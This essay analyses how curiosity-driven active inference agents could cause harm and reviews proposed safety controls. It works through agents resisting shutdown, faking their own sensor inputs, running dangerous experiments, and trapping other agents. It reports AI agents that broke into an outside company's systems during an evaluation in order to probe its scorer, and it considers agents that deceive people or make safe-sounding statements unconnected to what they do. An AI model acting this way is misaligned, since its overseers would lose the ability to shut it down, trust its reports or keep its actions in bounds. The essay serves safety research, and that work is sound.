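*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) derives the drives for knowledge and control from one objective. The agent minimises the divergence between what happens and a target distribution over its observations and other variables. The objective contains information gain if those other variables are hidden states or model parameters, and empowerment if they are the agent's own actions. A designer who includes only hidden states and parameters therefore explicitly rewards the agent for knowledge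 but not for control.

### The environments that capable agents come to seek

Hafner and his co-authors, who include Friston, also make an argument about where such agents end up. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. The argument goes as follows:

1. The target distribution is both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. The agent can reduce the divergence by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its beliefs.
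2. The model gives high probability to observations that it can learn to predict. These are therefore the observations the agent prefers.
3. The agent settles in a *niche*, a part of the environment that it can understand and continue to occupy despite disturbances. Within the niche, it encounters observations in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them.
4. A more flexible model can predict more kinds of observation, so its niche is larger.

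Suppose a house has ten rooms. A simple model describes three of them well, gives each of those a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other seven. An agent that matches this distribution spends 90 per cent of its time in those three rooms. With a richer model that describes all ten equally well, the agent divides its time equally among them.

Hafner and his co-authors present this as a way to build adaptable agents that need no task rewards. It also means that an agent can have a bounded objective, one with a finite best value, and still occupy more of the world as its model improves.

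They also say that active inference differs from their proposal. An active inference agent maximises the probability of its observations instead of matching the whole distribution, which leads to smaller niches when some places are noisier than others. The argument therefore applies less directly to agents that minimise expected free energy. It also doesn't cover how an agent gets its niche. The agent could move to a suitable place or rebuild the one it is in, which would have very different effects on everything else that lives there.

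### Paths that appear as the agent explores

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, simulated an active inference agent whose movements change its environment. Their example was "desire paths", the tracks that appear when enough people take the same shortcut across a park. Biologists call the general process *niche construction*. Earthworms, for example, change the soil they live in.

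The agent starts in one corner of an 8-by-8 grid and prefers to reach a target in another corner without stepping on closed squares. It has to step on a square to see whether it is open or closed. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts of what it has found at each square. The environment has its own counts, and each visit adds one to the count for "open", so squares become more walkable with use.

In a grid that barely changed, an agent with low initial counts learned quickly. On its first run of 16 moves, it went straight to the target and then explored nearby. By the fourth run it followed the shortest open route and had stopped exploring.

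In a grid that changed easily, the result depended on how fast the agent learned. A fast learner walked over closed squares once, concluded that they were closed and never went back. Its visits had begun to open a shortcut that it did not use. A slow learner took longer to accept that the squares were closed, so it walked the same way repeatedly until it had made a path. (The text and captions give different values for the initial counts, so the simulations show the pattern better than its size.)

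Bruineberg and his co-authors call this niche construction "unintentional". The agent's model leaves out the effect of its footsteps, so neither preferences nor curiosity could lead it to open a square on purpose. But inspecting a square always changes it. An agent can therefore lose interest in a place it has permanently changed, like the agent that drained the reservoir in the opening section.

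The changes can also make the agent uncertain again. Over 32 runs, the fast learner had the lowest free energy in the grid that barely changed. In the grid that changed easily, it continued to expect mild surprise because it kept altering the environment it was trying to predict.

Bruineberg and his co-authors attribute deliberate intervention to preferences. They compare an active inference agent without preferences to a rigorous scientist who probes the world to learn how it works. An agent with preferences is more like a "crooked scientist", who expects a particular result and changes the world to get it. The comparison fits the wedged gate, but it doesn't account for the cleaned window, since even a rigorous scientist would have reason to clean it.

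### People and other agents in the environment

An agent's environment may include other agents that are also learning. *A variational approach to niche construction* treats two simulated songbirds as each other's environment. When the birds can hear each other, their singing synchronises. Neither bird can confine or silence the other, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when controlling the other bird would be easier than mutual adjustment.

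Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots had the IC2 or niche creation rewards, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They also warn that an agent without safeguards might learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more.

No experiment in this section tests the warning. The agents could stop or rearrange only particles, a box, blocks and video game monsters, and in the Doom arena the researchers counted kills as a measure of successful control. *Active Inference with People* involves human participants, but its program selects an experimental design and cannot rebuild the participants' surroundings. The IC2 episodes lasted only 100 to 500 steps before the environment reset, so damage could not build up.

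The gate calculation gives some idea of what a purely curious agent might do around people. A person behaves less predictably when free than when locked in a room, so the agent would have reason to leave the person free. That is better for the person than being trapped, but the agent would also have reason to keep watching, to remove curtains, and to provoke the person if that made their next move more informative.

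### An agent that can falsify its own inputs

An agent might also change what its sensors report without changing the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that gives an agent direct control over its own inputs. The paper compares four theoretical agents, which seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions and knowledge, respectively.

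A reward-seeker whose reward depends only on its inputs has a strong reason to use the box, since it can feed itself whatever input brings the most reward. The knowledge-seeker described earlier has little reason to use it because, according to LessWrong's online encyclopedia entry *delusion box*, controlling the inputs reduces the information they carry about the environment. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeker then behaves as though its only task were to survive, and that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as expected throughout.

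Suppose the agent can cover the window with a screen and choose the picture it shows. A knowledge-seeking agent might try the screen once to see how it works. After that, it learns nothing from a fixed picture of a closed gate, so it does better by looking at the real gate.

An agent that minimises expected free energy has only part of this protection. If its preferences are over observations, the screen and the wedge score the same, because both guarantee that the agent sees a closed gate. While the gate still switches at random, the agent uses the screen only if it prefers a closed gate by more than 26 to 1.

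Now suppose the gate is stuck open and the agent knows it, so neither the gate nor the screen provides any information. With a preference of only 9 to 1, the real view has a pragmatic value of ln 0.1, or −2.303, and the picture has one of ln 0.9, or −0.105. The agent chooses the picture because its curiosity about the gate, the only term that favored the real view, is now zero.

As a remedy, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends basing the agent's goals on its model of the environment instead of on its inputs, and acknowledges that this requires an accurate model. The equivalent in active inference is to give the agent preferences over states. The screen does not move the gate, so it no longer helps the agent satisfy its preferences.

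But with preferences over states, the usual score also penalises ambiguity, and a picture that never changes has no ambiguity. If the window is dirty, with an ambiguity of 0.500 nats, the agent improves its next score by 0.500 nats when it covers the window with such a picture. A designer would have to reward information gain directly to remove that incentive, because a screen that always shows the same picture provides no information.

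## Safety arguments and proposed controls

In the gate calculation, only the agent's preferences limited its curiosity. People who see active inference as a route to safer AI rely on those preferences too, and they also argue that curiosity makes an agent careful.

### The argument that the score produces caution

Wen proposes building AI systems from many active inference agents that use a language model to write out their beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. Each agent looks for the observations it expects to learn most from. Wen considers this more efficient than chasing novelty and also sees it as a source of "self-verification and self-correction". If two of an agent's sensors disagree, the agent takes another reading or tries a third sensor. If they agree, it has no reason to revise its beliefs and carries on with its task.

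That last step is a claim that curiosity fades. In the proposal, "bounded" refers to bounded rationality, a limit on how much the agents compute. The "natural" risk aversion that Wen describes comes closest to limited effects, but Wen does not show how risk aversion would limit the agents' effects. Wen presents the information term only as a benefit. The design would also revive curiosity if prediction errors persisted, because a high-level agent would then create new agents with different initial beliefs and preferences. The system would gain new hypotheses but might lose the preferences that were supposed to keep it safe.

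In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) deal with the information term more directly. They use risk over states plus ambiguity, and both terms favor caution. The agent avoids actions that it predicts will lead to states its preferences make improbable, because the risk of those actions is high. To reduce ambiguity, it gathers information about its situation, which makes its estimate of the risk more accurate. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent mostly explores until it knows enough to keep the risk low. Their example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions before it starts on a request.

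Da Costa and colleagues claim both that the agent's curiosity fades and that its effects are limited. Both are true of the assistant because it experiments by asking questions. They also write that expected free energy is "in line with" proposals to penalise irreversible changes, but it has no term for irreversibility. A permanent change counts against a policy only if the result conflicts with the agent's preferences, and only for as many steps as the agent plans ahead.

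The paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments on safety. Its authors say a practical test would first require agents that can learn how other agents model the world, which nobody has yet built.

### When the risk term favours the unfamiliar

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) found that minimising risk does not always make an agent cautious. Their agents had to learn to cross a 3-by-3 grid. Some gave low risk scores to routes they had rarely tried, even though those routes did not reach the goal.

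Suppose the agent gives the goal square a preferred probability of 0.99 and each of the other eight squares 0.00125. A route that is certain to end on a wrong square has a risk of 6.7 nats. An unfamiliar route that is equally likely to end on any of the nine squares has a risk of 3.8 nats. Of the 2.9-nat difference, 0.7 comes from the one-in-nine chance of reaching the goal. The other 2.2 is the entropy of the prediction, which would be the same for any preferences.

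If one of the wrong squares is a pit, the agent still favours the unfamiliar route over a harmless wrong square unless it prefers the harmless square to the pit by about 300 billion to one. An agent that already knows a route to the goal avoids this problem because that route has a risk of only 0.01 nats.

Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, on top of the score's explicit rewards for learning. It is another form of the state information gain from the opening section. The agents can see which square they are on, so ambiguity is zero and all the entropy in the risk term is information gain. In a grid with no randomness, that entropy reflects the agent's ignorance of where its actions lead. The score also rewards this ignorance as parameter information gain, so it counts the same ignorance twice. A designer who deleted the explicit reward would leave the implicit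 one in place. The drive does fade, since the probabilities of some of these routes fell late in training.

### The case that these agents would protect themselves

Many AI safety researchers worry about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would adopt the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for such researchers, claims that active inference describes exactly this behaviour. The argument has four steps:

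1. The theory does not fix the period over which an agent minimises expected free energy.
2. The natural choice is the agent's whole life, which for an AI could be indefinite.
3. Over an indefinite period the total diverges, but the agent can still improve it by planning further ahead and carrying out its plans better.
4. Minimising expected free energy is therefore the same thing as instrumental convergence.

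The second step is a design choice, and the agents described so far plan a handful of moves ahead. The fourth does not follow from the third, because being able to plan better gives an agent no particular reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off. The comments on the post do not examine the inference. A reader asks whether one of the formula's probabilities belongs to the agent or to the real world, and the reply is that it belongs to the agent.

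The agent watching the gate shows what would settle the matter. Suppose the two positions of the gate and a blank view are its only possible observations, and its preferences give the positions 0.495 each and the blank view 0.01. Watching the gate for a minute has an expected free energy of 0.378, after subtracting 0.325 nats of information. What happens when the agent is off depends on how the designer scores that time:

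- If the agent counts a minute switched off as a blank view, the minute scores 4.605. The agent resists being switched off, mostly because it dislikes the blank view.
- If the agent does not count the time after a shutdown, each such minute scores zero. That is better than 0.378, so the agent would rather be off.

With a finite list of observations, the score for a step is never below zero, so a longer life can only add to the total the agent is trying to keep small. This is the opposite of what the post suggests. If the designer does count blank views, the agent is indifferent to shutdown when its preferred probability for a blank view is about 0.41. Without the information term, the figure would be one third, so curiosity makes the agent somewhat harder to switch off. In a world that never changes, this effect would disappear as the agent learned.

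An agent with preferences over states has another reason to stay on. If it prefers the gate closed, and its score includes the gate's position after a shutdown, it does better by staying on to close the gate. This is the usual argument for instrumental convergence, and it applies to any planner with such a goal.

Supporters of active inference also expect some of this behaviour. Wen predicts that the agents will conserve resources to get the most information per computation, protect themselves and form coalitions. Wen also recommends watching for "survival strategies" among obsolete agents. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a robot built to prevent harm might learn to protect itself, since it has to exist to help. As a safeguard, Wen proposes making agents state such intermediate goals in plain language and keeping records that people can audit. But Wen warns that other language-based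 systems may learn to produce safe-sounding statements unconnected to what they do, and agents under this proposal could learn to do the same.

The post also raises the worry that an advanced agent might come to see itself as a free energy minimiser, perhaps after reading about the theory, and prefer that self-image to the values its designers gave it. For this to happen, the agent's belief about what it is would have to become a preference that overrides others, and the post does not explain how.

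### One experiment can be enough

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir behind an old dam and thinks the dam is equally likely to hold or burst if the reservoir is full. Filling the reservoir would settle the question and give the agent 0.693 nats of information. Its curiosity about the dam would fall to zero after this single test, but the test could burst the dam and flood the valley.

The entropy limit caps how much the agent can learn about the dam, and so how many informative tests it can run. It does not cap the damage from each test, and here a single test is enough to do the harm. By contrast, an agent that photographs new stars every night could collect thousands of nats without disturbing anything. The amount of information an agent seeks is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effects, and a fading drive to gather information does not guarantee that those effects are limited.

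Learning can even make a dangerous test more attractive. Suppose an agent can test a reservoir by filling it, and prefers a dry valley to a flooded one by 9 to 1, or 2.20 nats. At even odds of a flood, filling the reservoir sacrifices 1.10 nats of pragmatic value to gain 0.693 nats of information, so the agent does not fill it. The agent then orders an inspection that is right nine times in ten, and a favorable report lowers the chance of a flood to 0.1. The information available from the test falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, but the sacrifice falls further, from 1.10 to 0.220 nats, so the agent now fills the reservoir.

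In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside company's systems. Their main aim was apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. These were not active inference agents, so the case shows only that AI agents can seek information in harmful ways.

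### How strong a preference against harm has to be

Defenders of active inference can reply that the agent at the dam has weak preferences. If it disliked floods enough, it would never fill the reservoir out of curiosity. This is correct, and the required strength follows from the score. Let ε be the chance that a test causes an accident, D the gap in log preference between safety and the accident, and I the information the test provides. The agent refuses the test if

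ε × D > I

If the test is about the accident itself, as at the dam, the information gain shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so a moderate preference is enough. If the test answers some other question and the accident is a side effect, the information gain stays the same however unlikely the accident is. The table gives the strength of preference needed in each case. The last column assumes that answering the other question yields 0.693 nats and that the agent treats the accident as noise.

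| Chance of an accident | Preference needed if the test is about the accident | Preference needed if the test answers another question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 270 to 1 | 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,700 to 1 | 10³⁰¹ to 1 |

An agent that preferred safety to an accident by ten trillion to one would still accept a 2 per cent chance of the accident to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question.

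These figures are for an agent that looks one step ahead. If the damage is permanent and the agent plans T steps ahead, it counts the damage T times but the information only once, so the condition becomes ε × D × T > I. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident and a hundred steps of planning, a preference of 2 to 1 is enough. Planning further ahead therefore makes an active inference agent much more careful about irreversible damage, but also gives it more ways to pursue its goals.

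A designer could instead set D directly to a very large value, such as 1,000 nats. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident would then lower an action's pragmatic value by a whole nat. Since few useful actions are completely safe, the agent might do very little.

The reply also holds only if the designer has thought of the harm. Suppose the agent could learn something about the base of the dam by draining the reservoir, which would kill the fish. If its preferences cover floods and water supply but not fish, D is zero for the fish, and 0.005 nats of information is enough to justify draining the reservoir when nothing else is at stake. For the reply to hold, the agent also has to foresee the harm, its preferences have to apply while it is learning, and it has to always take the best-scoring action. The usual probabilistic rule for choosing actions does not guarantee that last condition.

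Da Costa and colleagues offer a way to avoid listing harms. They define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model of the world, and harm as the negative of that quantity. The log evidence is high when things are as the person expects and wants them to be. An agent that learned the person's model could then work out what would harm them, including things its designer never mentioned. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the agent looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it may not protect them from dangers they cannot foresee. They also acknowledge that it might override a person's orders, or deceive them, for their own good. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. The definition would cover the fish only if someone the agent was looking after cared about them, or if the designer extended it to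 all agents in the ecosystem, which Da Costa and colleagues mention as an option.

### Lowering the curiosity coefficient

The most direct control is to reduce the weight on information gain. For an accident with a 1 in 100 chance, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 reduces the preference needed in the table's hardest column from 10³⁰:1 to 1,024:1. Li and colleagues recommend lowering the weight once an agent's estimates stop improving.

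The drawback of a low coefficient is that the agent stops learning sooner. With a coefficient of 0.1, the agent that faced a penalty of 0.01 nats per coin toss stops after three tosses instead of 48. In the calculation for the three-ball game with preferences switched on throughout, even a coefficient of 1 could be slightly too low for the agent ever to discover the rule.

A lower coefficient does not help with harms that the preferences leave out. If nothing weighs against draining the reservoir, any coefficient above zero gives the agent a reason to do it. Even with a coefficient of zero, a competent planner would run dangerous tests if the answers served its goals. If the agent has preferences over states, the penalty for ambiguity also remains unless the designer reduces it.

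### Stopping rules

Wen expects agents to learn stopping rules, called "complexity thermostats", that end an investigation at a fixed point. In Wen's example, an agent puts a puzzle aside after spending 15 minutes and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) on it. This limits the agent's effort but doesn't rule out quick, harmful actions, such as opening a floodgate. The agent may also return to the puzzle after learning new skills, so the unsolved puzzle gives it a reason to learn them.

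The three-ball agent in Friston and colleagues' work stops when it is confident enough, at odds of about nine million to one. Friston and colleagues accept that it may still jump to conclusions, and suggest that a designer could also set a minimum number of observations, much as scientists calculate before an experiment how much data they need. This would make early mistakes less likely but require more experiments.

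A confidence rule lets the agent keep testing longest when evidence is hardest to get, which may be when further tests do the most harm. The agent can also do harm before it stops. The three-ball agent gave many incorrect answers before its preferences switched on, and if each had meant an injury, those injuries would have happened while it was learning.

Each of these rules ends the search but makes the agent less adaptable. An agent that never reopens a question can't correct a wrong answer. If it is allowed to reopen questions when its predictions fail, it becomes curious again.

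### Multiplying the counts

Friston and colleagues suggest that once an agent has chosen a rule, a designer can suppress novelty seeking by multiplying the agent's Dirichlet counts by "some arbitrarily high number", such as 512. For a coin with a tally of one head and one tail, multiplying by 512 reduces the information gain from a toss from 0.193 nats to 0.0005. The agent still expects heads half the time, but it behaves as though it had seen over a thousand tosses.

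The agent then revises its estimate 512 times more slowly. If the coin starts landing heads every time, the agent needs 8 heads to raise its estimate of the chance of heads to 0.9 with the original tally, and 4,096 with the multiplied tally.

This matters most when the agent has chosen the wrong rule, as it did in one of the 64 games. Suppose its new counts for some combination of balls and choice are 512 for "correct" and none for "incorrect", but the true answer is "incorrect". If the agent keeps adding to its counts as before, it has to see that combination 512 times before it considers the two answers equally likely, and a whole game of 64 trials has only 320 moves. Friston and colleagues also mention the opposite choice, which is to leave the counts low and keep the agent "impressionable".

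Multiplying the counts also affects only parameter information gain, so the agent would remain just as curious about the colours of new balls or the position of the gate. It would be slow to discover that a lever it considers harmless has become dangerous, because it has lost both its interest in the lever and its ability to learn quickly from what it sees. A safer version would multiply the counts only for regularities that the designer has checked and expects to stay the same.

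### Hard and soft preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how the shape of an agent's preferences affects what it learns. They compared *hard* preferences, which put almost all the probability on one state, with *soft* ones, which spread it over several. They also varied *goal shaping*, in which the designer gives the agent a separate target for each step on the way to the goal.

The agents started in the top left corner of the grid and had to reach the bottom right. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six do this. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes:

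- *Hard preferences with goal shaping*: every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards.
- *Soft preferences with goal shaping*: the agents took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally late in training.
- *No goal shaping*: agents with either kind of preference learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 before recovering. In most episodes at least 60 per cent reached the goal.

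The agents with step-by-step targets and hard preferences kept to one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents without such targets found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a route, but did not test this.

A detailed script suppresses curiosity fairly well if the designer knows a safe route in advance. Hard preferences alone are less reliable. Without goal shaping, the risk term still drew agents towards unfamiliar routes, and soft preferences reduced this effect. A hard preference for a single goal also does little to rank the other outcomes. In the calculation with the pit, the agent gave all the harmless wrong squares the same tiny probability, and the designer had to make the pit far less probable than those squares to keep the agent out of it.

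### Restricting what counts as information

Instead of weakening curiosity in general, a designer can reward the agent only for learning about certain unknowns. Da Costa and colleagues do this in their sketch of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. They remove everything from the score except the harm to a target person:

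G = risk over the person's harm + ambiguity about the person's harm

The robot gets no credit for learning about dams, gates or coins unless this helps it to assess or reduce harm.

Even with the restriction, the robot always has more to learn about the person, because people's well-being, like the position of the gate, changes unpredictably. The ambiguity term also permanently favours clearer signals. If asking the person how they are gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and an implanted sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, the sensor improves the robot's score by 0.269 nats at every step.

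Implanting the sensor might harm the person. If the robot's preferences put a probability of 0.99 on low harm and 0.01 on high harm, it would accept a rise in the chance of high harm from 1 per cent to nearly 15 per cent in return for the sensor. If the preferred probability of high harm were one in a million, the robot would still accept a chance of almost 3 per cent.

A further problem is that the risk term is lowest when the robot's predicted outcomes match its preferred distribution, even if that distribution includes some harm. With preferences of 0.99 for low harm and 0.01 for high harm, a 1 per cent chance of high harm has a risk of zero, while certain safety has a risk of 0.010, so the robot slightly prefers the 1 per cent chance of high harm. Da Costa and colleagues suggest an exponential preference, in which greater harm is less and less probable, but the lowest risk still comes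 from a spread of harm levels. To minimise harm, a designer would have to score it by its log preference alone, without the entropy term that makes the agent match the distribution.

Restricting curiosity makes an agent less adaptable because the designer has to decide in advance what is worth knowing. For example, a robot rewarded only for learning about the kinds of harm it already recognises has no direct incentive to look for new kinds.

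The Alignment Forum post suggests restricting how an agent gathers information instead of what it gathers information about. In active inference, an agent's *Markov blanket* is the boundary through which it senses and acts on the world. The post raises the possibility of making people part of that boundary, so that the agent could perceive the world only by talking to them. The agent could not drain a reservoir itself to see what happened, but it could ask someone else to do it. Because people would be its only source of information, its curiosity would be directed entirely at questioning and persuading them. It would also learn more slowly, and only what people could tell it.

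### A gatekeeper outside the agent

The remaining control leaves the agent as it is and has a separate program check its plans. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gatekeeper that predicts the results of an agent's policy and scores them using the preferences of the people affected. The agent cannot see those preferences, which should make it harder to exploit flaws in them. The score, called *cumulative risk exposure*, adds up the free energy predicted for future steps, giving later steps less weight. If the score passes a threshold, the gatekeeper intervenes.

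Walters and colleagues suggest using expected free energy in fields where exploration is welcome, such as research or the arts, and the free energy of the future in safety-critical uses. They use the version of the latter that counts information gain as a cost, so a gatekeeper for the person at the fridge would treat the sniff as riskier than the useless date stamp.

Penalising information discourages harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones. A question worth 0.693 nats incurs the same penalty whether the gatekeeper answers it by reading a book or by filling the reservoir. The penalty also disappears once the gatekeeper is sure of the result, so only its preferences protect against damage it can predict. This gatekeeper would also favour wedging the gate, because a wedged gate provides no information.

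Walters and colleagues tested the gatekeeper in a simulation of highway traffic. Each run had 24 vehicles, and gatekeepers controlled none, 4 or 12 of them. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and averaged its risk estimate with those of its neighbours. If the risk was too high, it switched its vehicle from an aggressive "Hotshot" driving style to a "Defensive" one, and it switched back when the danger had passed.

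The researchers ran each set-up 1,200 times for 80 steps. With four gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than when all 12 studied vehicles drove aggressively. With 12 gatekeepers, the crash rate was close to that of all-defensive driving for the first half of the run but later rose above it. Around step 25, the vehicles did better than with either fixed style on the overall measure, which combines speed, crashes and safe distances.

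This is evidence that a gatekeeper with a good forecast can reduce harm, but it does not test any control on curiosity. The gatekeepers could see everything that mattered, so Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms. They note that the score then equals discounted expected utility. The vehicles had no curiosity either, because they followed fixed driving rules.

A gatekeeper for a curious agent would face a harder task than the highway gatekeepers, which predicted traffic with a simulator and could recognize a crash. An experiment is informative because its outcome is uncertain, so a gatekeeper with no more information than the agent cannot rule out a bad result. It would have to forbid tests whose worst plausible outcome is unacceptable, including many that would have been safe and useful. Looking ten steps ahead would also miss slower damage, such as a dam that weakens for a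 year before it bursts.
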